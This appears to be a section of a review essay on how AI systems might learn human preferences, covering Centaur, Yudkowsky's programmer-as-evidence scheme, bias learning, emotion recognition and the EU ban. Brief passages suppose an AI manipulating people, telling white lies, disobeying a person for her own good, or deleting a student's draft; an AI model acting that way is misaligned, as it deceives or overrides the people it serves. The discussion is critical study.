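*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, on choices that people had made in psychological experiments. The model was given a description of each experiment and the participant's earlier choices, then gave a probability for each possible next choice. Without any training on these experiments, Llama gave the participant's actual choice a typical probability of 56 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks.

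The team then trained Llama further on people's choices, which raised the figure to 64 per cent. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on a study in which players of economic games predict what another player will do. It was right 64 per cent of the time when the other player was human, and 35 per cent of the time when it was an artificial agent with matching statistics. The people in the original study also predicted human players better than artificial ones. Centaur had evidently learned expectations that fit people in particular, which is part of what Armstrong thought designers would have to put in by hand.

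His claim is stronger when applied to preferences. Predicting that the woman will eat cake does not show whether she is giving in to temptation, so someone has to decide what counts as giving in. Language models may have learned an answer from human writing, which is full of people who give in to temptation and regret it. Nobody would then need to write the assumptions in, but the system would inherit its sources' assumptions about sensible behaviour, which differ between cultures.

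### What the programmers meant

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposes a system that learns about its goal from its programmers. Yudkowsky calls this goal Friendliness, which roughly means benefiting people and not harming them. The system treats whatever the programmers write about Friendliness as evidence about something they know about but may have described badly, not as a definition.

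He works through an example. The system thinks an act is 90 per cent likely to be Friendly, and it makes these assumptions about the programmers:

| | They call it Friendly | They call it unfriendly | They stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it is Friendly | 80% | 0.01% | 19.99% |
| If it is unfriendly | 1% | 90% | 9% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the act is unfriendly rises from 10 to 99.9 per cent if the programmers object. The probability that it is Friendly rises from 90 to 99.86 per cent if they approve, and to 95.24 per cent if they say nothing.

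The objection raises the system's estimate so much because the system assumes that the programmers almost never object to a harmless act. If they objected to 5 per cent of harmless acts, their objection would raise the probability of harm only to 67 per cent.

Yudkowsky extends the idea to mistakes. If a system is typing "friendly" and a stray "q" appears after the "r", it should normally delete the letter and carry on, because the "q" was not part of the plan. He wants the system to treat a programmer's typing error, a bug or a badly designed goal the same way, as a departure from what people intended. In one of his illustrations, a programmer tells a system to love its mother and father, and the system starts turning the universe into copies of them. A better-designed system would suspect that it had misunderstood and ask before acting.

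The programmers may also say that something is a bad idea without knowing exactly why. Yudkowsky calls this an anchor. If their stated reason turns out to be wrong, the system looks for a better reason that they may have sensed but failed to express, instead of simply dropping the warning.

All of this depends on trusting the programmers, and the system learns to trust them partly because they say it should. Yudkowsky accepts that this is circular but thinks the approach can still work, because the system can check their record. If they make 100 claims with 95 per cent confidence and about 95 prove true, the trust is justified. But if the system has independent reasons to think them dishonest, no reassurance from them will help, since dishonest programmers would say the same things.

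That check works for claims about the world, such as whether curiosity leads to discoveries. It works less well for values, where the programmers' judgment may be the only evidence. Anyone can find a stray "q" in "friendly" by checking a dictionary, but no comparable reference shows which parts of a moral outlook are errors. To separate a prejudice from a value, the system needs an account of how people go wrong, so Yudkowsky's approach also requires a human model. He wanted the final result to rest on traits that nearly all humans share, not on the programmers' personal beliefs. Sarma and Hay later looked for a similar basis in mammalian emotion.

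### Modelling another mind

A system could also try to reconstruct a person's whole model of the world. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) uses active inference, a theory that describes living things as acting to make their experience match their own model of the world. In this theory, the model includes the agent's preferences, because it describes how things should go from the agent's point of view. An AI system that learned someone's model would therefore learn what that person wants.

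One proposal defines a person's well-being as the natural logarithm of the probability that her model assigns to what she experiences, and harm as the negative of that number. If her model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a quiet evening and she has one, her well-being is about −0.1. If it assigns a probability of one in a million to winning the lottery and she wins, her well-being is about −13.8, so the definition, taken literally, counts the win as a serious harm.

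A defender would reply that the probabilities represent how she thinks life should go, not what she forecasts, so a welcome surprise would score well. The definition then makes more sense, but the learner has to separate her hopes from her forecasts. Both affect what she does, so separating them involves the same ambiguity as separating preferences from beliefs.

Da Costa and colleagues describe a shortcut for learning another agent's model, which is to assume that the other is like oneself and use a model of oneself as a model of the other. Two people can often rely on this because they have similar bodies and upbringings, but an AI system shares neither with people. A system that never felt tempted would conclude from the woman's evenings that she simply prefers cake. When the other agent is built differently, the learner has to discover the structure of the other's model from scratch.

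No existing system can do this, and Da Costa and colleagues call this part of their work "necessarily conceptual". They cite computational psychiatry as a modest precedent. Researchers in that field routinely compare several models of a patient's choices and select the one that explains them best, but they list the candidate models in advance.

Da Costa and colleagues also warn that understanding people does not make a system kind. A hostile system could use that knowledge to manipulate them, and a benevolent one might tell white lies. A system that maximised someone's well-being might disobey her if it judged that she would be better off. They suggest limiting what such systems can do until they understand people well enough.

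### Learning how people err

All these schemes leave open how a learner should treat human mistakes. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that assumed she was giving in to short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

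If an AI system correctly models a person's bias, it can learn more about what she wants than it could if she were perfectly rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which someone stands near a hole with rewards in two directions. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so her choice reveals her preference.

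Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn someone's biases without being told which ones to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann had ruled out doing this with no assumptions, so Shah and colleagues made some weak ones. They assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also either told the system what the person wanted in some of the tasks or had it assume that the person's planning is close to ideal.

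The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version that made random errors. A neural network took a map and a reward function and predicted the person's moves. Where the rewards were known, the researchers adjusted the network until its predictions matched the person's moves, so that it learned how the person planned. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward function for new maps until the predictions matched.

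To score each method, they calculated how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function.

| How the system modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed the noisy-choice formula | 80% |
| Learned the planning from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Started from perfect planning, then learned planning and rewards together | 86% |

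Learning the biases beat both standard assumptions, but the network that learned them could plan only approximately. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning program scored 98 per cent, while the network that learned from known rewards scored 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning biases, and recommended combining data with what psychologists already know.

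Their full results support that conclusion only for people who made no random errors. With those people, the exact program beat the network that learned from known rewards on every type of bias. When people also made random errors, the exact program relied on the wrong model of them and usually did worse than the network, scoring below 9 per cent for two types of bias.

When the researchers dropped the starting assumption of near-perfect planning and let the system learn planning and rewards together, its score fell to about 3 per cent. Yet this version predicted moves on new maps best. For the perfect planners, it was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from rational planning. It had found a combination of planner and rewards that fitted the behaviour but had almost nothing to do with what the person wanted, as Armstrong and Mindermann's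 theorem allows.

The study by Shah and colleagues involved no real people. They consider it a very strong assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks. For example, someone may be overconfident about deadlines but cautious about money.

### Ten million human choices

Centaur is the largest attempt so far to learn human choice from data. Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning, planning and other subjects. The team rewrote them all as plain text and trained Llama to predict the participants' responses. The training changed only added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

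The team held back a tenth of the participants for testing, and the 64 per cent reported above comes from this group. It had also built specialised psychological models for some of the experiments, and Centaur beat them in all but one of those experiments. The next tests used experiments that were not in the training data. The figures, calculated from the published scores, are the typical probabilities a model gave to the choices people made.

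| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar planning task, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine game with three machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning questions | 19% | 15% | None built |

The first two rows show that Centaur can handle changes that a narrower model cannot. The third is weaker evidence, because Centaur improved on Llama but did not predict people's answers well. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers, and 19 per cent is about what a model would score by giving each of the five equal probability. The team reports good results on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

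*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. The paper adds that the same method would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not a human produced them. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial players only partly answers this objection, which is about what the method could learn from other data.

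*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a related objection, that two systems can give the same answers by different processes. Centaur's developers, Binz and colleagues, assume functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of, and the critics want them to defend that assumption. The developers do offer some evidence besides Centaur's match with people's choices. Centaur's uncertainty helped to predict how long people took to respond, and its internal activity matched brain scans better after training than before. But a correlation with brain activity does not show that Centaur works the way the brain does.

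Possible shortcuts matter more to a value learner than whether a model processes information as people do, since it could do without human-like processing if the predictions were reliable. In the main test, Centaur was given each participant's earlier choices. People repeat themselves, so a model could score well by continuing the pattern while making little use of information about the task. Such a model would be a poor substitute for a participant, because it would have no earlier choices to continue.

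Binz and colleagues' best evidence that Centaur does more than repeat earlier choices comes from tests in which it generated a whole session, with its own choices fed back to it. In a gambling task it scored 54.1 on average, close to people's 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In a planning task, its simulated sessions reproduced the participants' mix of strategies. These results make it unlikely that Centaur only repeats earlier choices in those tasks. However, they cover only a few of the 160 experiments, and a model can match the spread of behaviour in a group without accurately simulating any particular person.

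Even if Centaur predicted behaviour perfectly, its predictions would not show what people prefer. But its data include choices made by people whose aims are roughly known, which Shah and colleagues' method needs. In many laboratory games, participants are trying to earn points, so researchers can see how they fall short. A learner could estimate people's biases from these games and then use them to interpret choices whose aims are unknown. This assumes that people err in the same way when they choose between slot machines as when they choose a career or a spouse.

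### The price of each assumption

| What designers supply | What it buys | What it costs if false |
|---|---|---|
| Seven mammalian emotions (Sarma and Hay) | Good guesses about a household after a few scenes | The learner misreads feelings that a culture divides up differently |
| Preferences are comparisons in the mind (Armstrong) | A way to tell wishes from mistakes without relying on behaviour | Passing daydreams and worries count as things the person wants |
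| Programmers rarely misreport what they value (Yudkowsky) | One objection can overturn a confident error | The system takes a prejudice that they all share as confirmation |
| Other minds resemble the learner's own (Da Costa and colleagues) | A ready-made model of each new person | The system mistakes its own outlook for theirs |
| People plan alike in similar tasks, and nearly rationally (Shah and colleagues) | Rewards inferred despite unknown biases | The inferred rewards may be worthless |
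| Laboratory choices resemble choices in life (Binz and colleagues) | Predictions across many kinds of task | The system is confident about situations that no experiment covered |

Some of these errors would show up in use. If people's laboratory choices were a poor guide to their choices in everyday life, Centaur's predictions would be wrong outside the laboratory, and researchers could measure by how much. A learner that overestimated how attached people are to their pets could correct itself with enough data from farmers.

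If a system makes a wrong assumption about which human choices are mistakes, the error is hard to detect, because the system uses that assumption to interpret all the behaviour it observes. Shah and colleagues could tell that the model that best predicted behaviour had inferred almost worthless rewards only because they had chosen the true rewards themselves. With real people, nobody knows the true rewards, so a designer would have to compare the inferred ones with other evidence, such as what people say they want and how they seem to feel when they get it.

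## Facial expression, voice and body as evidence of feeling

One way to check an inferred preference is to watch how people react when they get what they supposedly wanted. This requires inferring a feeling from an expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, and then inferring from that feeling what the person wants.

A system that infers feelings from expressions, and wants from feelings, can go wrong at either step. In an experiment by Pamela Cole, preschool children received a beautifully wrapped present that turned out to be something disappointing, such as broken sunglasses. In front of the adult who had given it to them, they smiled and said thank you, though they often looked down, slumped and made negative remarks about the present. A system that took the smiles for pleasure would give them more presents like it. The second inference can also fail. If a widow refuses a pill for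 her grief, a system could be right that she feels terrible but wrong that she wants the feeling to stop.

### How often the face matches the feeling

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the first inference. The review concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, the most studied emotions. It covered adults in industrialised countries, people in remote societies, children and people born blind, and separated studies of the faces people make from studies of how observers interpret faces.

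A scowl can serve as a sign of anger only if angry people usually scowl (reliability) and people who aren't angry seldom do (specificity). Both patterns must also hold across situations and cultures (generalisability).

On reliability, the review draws on a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants. Researchers had recorded people's faces while exposing them to things meant to arouse an emotion. The expected expression appeared 22 per cent of the time on average, and between 11 and 35 per cent for individual emotions. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) later put the average co-occurrence of emotion and expected expression at 0.13 for studies that measured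 complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones counted too.

There is much less evidence on specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. That rate affects how much a robot can infer from a face. Suppose a woman is angry in 10 per cent of the moments when a household robot looks at her, and scowls in 22 per cent of those. If she also scowls in 5 per cent of the other moments, perhaps while concentrating, then by Bayes' rule a scowl raises the probability that she is angry from 10 to 33 per cent. If she scowls in 20 per cent of the other moments, it raises the probability only to 11 per cent. In both cases, the robot learns almost nothing from the absence of a scowl, because the probability stays above 8 per cent.

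Smiles are also unreliable evidence of feeling. Researchers have long regarded the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. But in two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced one. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

The voice may sometimes be better evidence of feeling than the face. Barrett and colleagues describe a study that filmed families at home for four days. In situations the researchers classed as involving anger, children raised their voices 42 per cent of the time, whined about 21 per cent of the time and scowled 16 per cent of the time. The researchers suggested that children do what is likely to work, and a parent can ignore a scowl more easily than a whine.

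### Culture and context

In the 1960s the psychologist Paul Ekman asked Fore people in Papua New Guinea to make the face they would make if they were the person in a short story. American students then picked the emotion each face showed from a list of six. They chose the intended emotion 73 per cent of the time for happiness and 51 per cent for anger, but only 18 per cent for fear, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the faces people in remote societies make spontaneously when they feel something.

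People from different cultures can interpret the same facial expression differently. Western observers associate wide eyes and a gasp with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand interpret them as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception in a community in northern Tanzania. According to the 2026 article *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, broad smiles suggest competence in Western societies but may suggest naivety or incompetence in Eastern ones. A system that learned to interpret smiles from people in one country could therefore misjudge people in another.

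Situation matters within a culture too. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. The actors' expressions were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise, and observers judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

### The case for common expressions

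*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, uses their own numbers to defend the idea of common expressions. It points out that the association they found is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 per cent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. It adds that the association would have been stronger if their main analyses had included some studies they left out, such as those that followed the same people through several emotions.

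Both sides can be right. A correlation of 0.3 is good evidence that feelings influence faces. But it also means that differences in one measure account for only about 9 per cent of the differences in the other, which is little help to a robot that has to decide whether a particular person is angry now.

A stronger defence of basic emotion theory is that its critics test too narrow a version of it. Keltner, Tracy and colleagues (2019), in *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says*, object to judging it by six emotions and the face alone. In Emotion Researcher's *Keltner and Cordaro vs. Fridlund vs. Russell*, two defenders accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and count gaze, voice, head movements, posture and touch as part of the signal. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026) lists jealousy, envy, regret and pleasure at another's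 misfortune among the emotions that seem to have no distinct facial expression, while pride and shame involve the body. It argues that whether an emotion has a visible sign depends on whether showing it benefited our ancestors, and an envious person usually gains nothing by showing envy.

Larger datasets also give the defenders some support. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Bownds, 2020) describes how Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to study recordings of real-world behaviour. The finding in its title does not show what people felt in those contexts. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* gives more direct evidence of feeling, because it compared 45,231 videos of people's reactions with the feelings they reported, across North America, Europe and Japan. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish reported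 experiences. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) argues that sensitive cameras can detect facial patterns linked to specific emotions, not only to how pleasant or intense a feeling is.

Recent evidence supports the critics. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, a 2025 study, put speakers into angry, joyful or sad states, which the speakers' own reports confirmed. Anger and sadness measured from their faces did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Measured joy was lower when speakers were sad, but did not differ significantly between joyful and angry speakers. *From seeing to showing* (2026), a review of the few neuroscience studies on the subject, adds that people may, for social reasons, make faces that contradict their feelings, and that the same event produces different faces even in the same person.

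Lisa Feldman Barrett and Paul Ekman disagree less than they seem to about what facial expressions reveal. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an essay that reviews both sides, concludes that each side is right to reject the view it attributes to the other. Hardly anyone now believes that every angry person scowls, and Barrett and colleagues do not think that faces are meaningless. A reasonable reading of the evidence is that expressions should slightly shift an AI system's estimates of what someone feels, by an amount that depends on the person and the situation.

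### What observers' labels measure

To train or test a system that judges feelings, researchers usually ask observers to label photographs and treat the labels as the correct answers. In most research on emotion perception, the people in the photographs were posing and did not feel the emotion. The labels can therefore be checked only against other labels, not against what the people felt.

If ten observers label a photograph of a scowling man "angry" when he was trying to read a distant sign, a system scored against their labels is marked correct for answering "angry" too. Even if observers make this mistake with half of all scowls, a system that copies every label will score 100 per cent. Barrett and colleagues therefore want researchers to call this score agreement instead of accuracy.

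The way researchers ask can also inflate the agreement. In 83 of the 87 studies in a 2002 meta-analysis, people could only choose from a short list, usually of emotion words. Someone looking at a scowl then can't answer "confused", "hungry" or "wants to be left alone". Agreement falls when people choose their own words.

Asking the person in the photograph what they felt is better than relying on observers, because the person has evidence that observers lack. Self-reports can still be unreliable, because people may have an emotion without noticing it, and some have alexithymia, a difficulty in putting feelings into words.

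Changes in heart rate, sweating and brain activity can be measured without relying on anyone's judgement, but someone still has to interpret them. When people are angry, their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, may go up, go down or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions. Studies often find a bodily or neural pattern that separates one emotion from another, but the pattern tends to differ from study to study. The method is also circular, because researchers looking for the bodily signature of anger must first decide who is angry, usually by asking or guessing.

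Barrett and colleagues suggest studying each person in depth by recording face, posture, voice and bodily changes in many everyday situations. This would suit a household robot, which sees the same few people every day. It could learn that one of them goes quiet when she is angry, but she would have to tell it this at some point.

### How well AI systems judge feelings

Programs that identify facial movements agree with trained human coders more than 90 per cent of the time on clear laboratory photographs. In a 2017 competition, 38 programs trained on a million images did worse on less controlled images, with accuracy below 83 per cent and a score below 0.65 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed movements and false alarms. *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor* (2026) cites a study in an Eastern setting in which commercial software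 recognised happiness and surprise but had more trouble with anger, disgust, fear and sadness.

Today's multimodal models, which process images, sound and text together, analyse images far better than the programs of 2017. But the main limit remains, because even a perfect scowl detector would miss every angry person who isn't scowling. These models can gain more from context, such as what has just happened and what the person said about it, than from better vision.

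If a test of emotion recognition uses observers' labels as its answer key, a language model that scores well has learned what people would say about someone's feelings. That knowledge is useful, and enough for writing a tactful letter, but the score does not show that the model can tell when most observers are wrong, as they would be about a child who hides disappointment by smiling at broken sunglasses. Testing that would require the person's own report, or a situation in which researchers already know what the person wants.

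### From a feeling to beliefs and desires

People's feelings depend on what they wanted and expected, so observers can use those feelings to infer wants and expectations. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) describes reasoning from emotions to other mental states as one of the inferences people routinely make about one another.

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested how well people can infer what someone believes and wants from her emotional reactions. They varied whether a character had wanted, expected or caused an outcome. In every condition, participants could tell what she had wanted. When she had only observed the outcome, how well they could infer what she had believed depended on whether they saw only her reaction to the outcome or also her earlier reaction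 to what she expected. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, found something similar in 122 children aged about five. When a character looked equally happy or unhappy before and after the outcome, the children could tell what she wanted but not consistently what she had believed.

A player who looks disappointed after winning shows how the inference works. Suppose a woman beats a friend in a quiz and beams when the host announces the result. The host then hands her the prize, which is £20, and her face falls. A learner considers three explanations, with invented figures:

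| Explanation | Prior | Probability of disappointment at £20 | Estimate after the disappointment | Probability of beaming at the result | Estimate after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted the money and expected about £20 | 60% | 5% | 11% | 80% | 14% |
| She wanted the money and expected about £100 | 30% | 60% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| She wanted her friend to win | 10% | 60% | 22% | 10% | 3% |

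Given her disappointment, she probably expected more, but there is a fair chance that she never wanted to win. Her earlier reaction makes the second explanation unlikely. Her choices could not have shown what she expected, because she would have accepted the prize either way.

If a learner treated her disappointment in the example as the value of the outcome, it would wrongly conclude that winning £20 was bad for her and try to spare her from it next time. She would still rather have £20 than nothing. Disappointment reflects the gap between what she got and what she expected, so a learner has to work out what she expected before it can use the feeling to rank outcomes.

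*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a fuller model of such reasoning for people facing a social dilemma in public with a lot of money at stake. The model first uses a player's actions to infer their beliefs and preferences, including a preference for fairness and a wish to keep a good reputation. It then compares the outcome with the player's expectations and preferences, and uses these comparisons to predict 20 emotions, including joy, relief, guilt and envy. Preferences about money alone were not enough to explain the emotions that human observers predicted.

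The model predicts emotions from beliefs and preferences, but Bayes' rule can reverse it to infer beliefs and preferences from emotions. Such a model could supply the reaction probabilities that the quiz example assumed. However, Houlihan and colleagues fitted theirs to observers' predictions, so it represents what people think players would feel, which may differ from what the players felt.

People's reactions can help explain their choices. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf, and it is unclear whether he wanted them or misread the label. If his face falls when he opens the can at home, a misread label becomes much more likely. This inference works only if the learner assumes that people are usually pleased to get what they want and that their faces show it. The second assumption would fail if a friend cooked the anchovies for Ben and he smiled to be polite.

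### Training agents on people's reactions

A system can also learn directly how people react to good and bad events, without identifying which emotion a face expresses. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried this with 17 people who watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay rose and fell with the taxi's score, so the researchers knew what the participants wanted. Earlier experiments had asked people to teach a machine with their faces, but these participants knew only that the team was recording their reactions for research.

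Software extracted facial and head movements from the videos, and a neural network learned to predict from them which of the three events had just happened, without access to the state of the game. The researchers then tested whether the network could put the events in the right order from the reactions in a recording it had not seen. They scored the order from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (exactly right), with 0 expected from guessing.

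The network did significantly better than guessing. The task is hard for people too. When the six researchers tried to rank the events from the recordings, with the objects disguised, they averaged about 0.21. One scored 0.57, and another did worse than chance.

Ten new people then watched a taxi that adjusted its behaviour to their reactions in real time. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a taxi moving at random, and in seven it ended up favouring an estimate of the rewards that led to the best behaviour. Cui and colleagues also tested the network on a different task, in which 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort cans for recycling. Averaged over these people, the network's ranking of eight attempts scored 0.70.

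This design avoids the problem with observers' labels, because the payments establish the correct answers. The setup also made the network's task easier. Participants sat in an isolated room with nothing to do but watch, every event mattered to them, and the taxi had only a few possible rankings to choose between. At home, someone who frowns near a robot may be frowning at her phone. Cui and colleagues name this as the natural next problem. They also point out that reactions depend on people's expectations, which the network did not account for. Someone who has watched the taxi crash ten times may no longer react to the eleventh crash, even though she dislikes it just as much.

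How a system uses signals such as facial expressions matters as much as the quality of those signals. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier project by Zadok and others that predicted when people would smile during a task and steered an agent towards whatever made smiling more likely. This resembles, on a small scale, Bill Hibbard's plan to reward machines for recognised happiness. EMPATHIC instead uses reactions as evidence about a reward that exists independently of them. Even so, people who know that a machine is adapting to their faces may start performing for it. Cui and colleagues also warn that companies could record reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent and use them to make the messages more persuasive.

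### The European ban

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act's preamble expresses serious concern about the scientific basis of such systems, because expressions of emotion vary across cultures and situations, and even in the same person over time. It lists their main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three that Barrett and colleagues had identified. It adds that the systems are intrusive and may discriminate, and that employers and schools hold power over the people they would be watching. Better technology would weaken the scientific objection but not the one about power, since an employer who could reliably detect resentment would have more power over staff than one who was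 guessing.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment of July 2026, kept the ban in place. It also added bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material to Article 5 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind apply from 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

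An office assistant that watched employees' faces to find out which meetings made them unhappy would be illegal in the EU, while a household robot could do much the same if it met the high-risk rules. It is less clear how the ban applies to a system like EMPATHIC, which turns reactions into rewards without naming an emotion.

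## Published research as evidence

A household robot that watches its family learns about a few people in the situations that arise at home. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have run experiments for more than a century to find out what people feel and want, and an AI system could start from their results. They have already studied many of the things a value learner must make assumptions about, such as how strongly nearby sweets tempt people or how often angry people scowl.

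### What experiments add

An experiment can separate explanations that fit everyday behaviour equally well. The woman who eats cake in the evening and buys fruit in the shop may prefer fruit and give in to temptation at home, or she may prefer cake and feel embarrassed when neighbours can see her basket. An experimenter could pick some shoppers at random and let them shop unseen. On the figures used earlier, a woman like her would still buy fruit 70 per cent of the time if the first explanation is right, but only 20 per cent if the second is. Picking the shoppers at random matters because those who seek out privacy may also have different tastes.

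Research also covers people whom a household robot will probably never meet. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe a patient whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. When experimenters showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere only, he got up and walked away. Asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. This answer came from his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word, and was an honest but wrong guess at his own motive.

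People with intact brains do something similar. In another study that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, men pointed at the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Very few men noticed, and those who didn't readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although they had chosen a solemn-faced woman. A learner that relies on people's stated reasons needs to know that people may explain a choice they didn't make. It would be unlikely to learn this by observing people at home, where nobody swaps the options.

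Laboratory instruments can also measure quantities that can't be observed in behaviour. Muehlhauser (2011), in *A Crash Course in the Neuroscience of Human Motivation*, describes how Wolfram Schultz recorded individual dopamine neurons in monkeys while a speaker played a tone and a spout released a drop of water. At first the neurons fired in response to the water. After some practice they fired in response to the tone instead, and if no water followed, their firing dropped below its normal rate. The neurons were responding to the difference between the reward the monkey expected and the reward it got, which someone watching the monkey drink would not have seen.

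### What averages leave out

Most studies report results for groups, but they can give a household robot a sensible first guess about a particular person. A single piece of evidence about that person can outweigh it. Suppose a study finds that 80 per cent of recently bereaved people welcome unannounced visits. The robot can start with a probability of 80 per cent that the widow next door would welcome one. Suppose she doesn't answer the doorbell, and the probability of this is 0.1 if she welcomes visits and 0.7 if she doesn't. The robot's estimate then falls to 36 per cent.

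An average may also fail to describe any individual. A drug that cheers up half of all patients and upsets the other half equally has an average effect of zero on mood.

Research is also limited to situations that someone thought to study. Economists have run many experiments on how people divide small sums with strangers, but these don't cover how a family would feel about a machine that gives away a dead grandfather's coat. To predict that, an AI system would have to extrapolate from studies of grief, gifts and property, which don't show how far the extrapolation holds.

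### A utility function in the brain

Muehlhauser hoped that neuroscience would reveal what people value more directly than their choices do. One experiment he describes offered monkeys a choice between 0.13 millilitres of juice at once and 0.2 millilitres after a delay. If a monkey will wait 8 seconds for the larger drink but not 12, its discounting rate k under the hyperbolic formula introduced earlier must lie between about 0.045 and 0.067 per second. The researchers also recorded neurons involved in the choice, whose firing fell with the delay along the same curve that described the monkey's decisions.

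Muehlhauser and Helm propose using research on how the brain values actions to explain why people's choices are inconsistent. A "model-free" system repeats whatever brought a reward before, while a "model-based" system imagines the results of each option and compares them. A man who has moved house and absent-mindedly drives to his old address is following the model-free system. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a person may have a consistent but "hidden" utility function in the model-based system, which behaviour does not reliably express because the model-free system interferes.

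To recover it, researchers would use neuroscience to predict when, and by how much, the model-free system overrules the model-based one, and adjust for this when interpreting the person's choices. In the cake example, the learner would get the strength of the evening temptation from brain research instead of assuming it. If that strength were 2, the learner could infer that the woman prefers fruit by about 0.61. Muehlhauser and Helm would then extrapolate the recovered values to what the person would want if she knew more and had the desires she wishes she had.

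The weakest point is the claim that the two systems give separate answers. *The Neuroscience of Desire* (Muehlhauser, 2011) describes a dispute among neuroscientists over this claim. Some thought that different systems assign conflicting values to the same act, and others that all the systems contribute to one final valuation. Muehlhauser thought neither view had clearly won but leaned towards the second. If the second view is right, researchers may find no separate, more consistent utility function to extract.

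Even if the systems are separate, somebody has to decide that the model-based one represents the real person. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that people would endorse it on reflection, which makes approval the standard. That is convincing for the man who drove to his old address out of habit, but less so for a man who has brought his wife tea every morning for thirty years without deliberating. A learner that ignored his habits would lose much of the evidence that he loves her.

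The brain's signals are also hard to turn into a ranking. Muehlhauser and Helm report that the brain usually encodes value relative to a reference point, such as what the person already owns or is looking at, so the signal for the same object can change when she looks at something else. In a summary of the field, Muehlhauser described human utilities as numbers from 0 to 1,000, in nerve impulses per second. One reader objected that something a person counts as bad could still score highly on this scale.

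### A learner that works like a scientist

In another proposal, the AI system itself studies human preferences scientifically. It keeps several rival hypotheses about what people want, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and looks for cheap, low-risk experiments that would distinguish between them.

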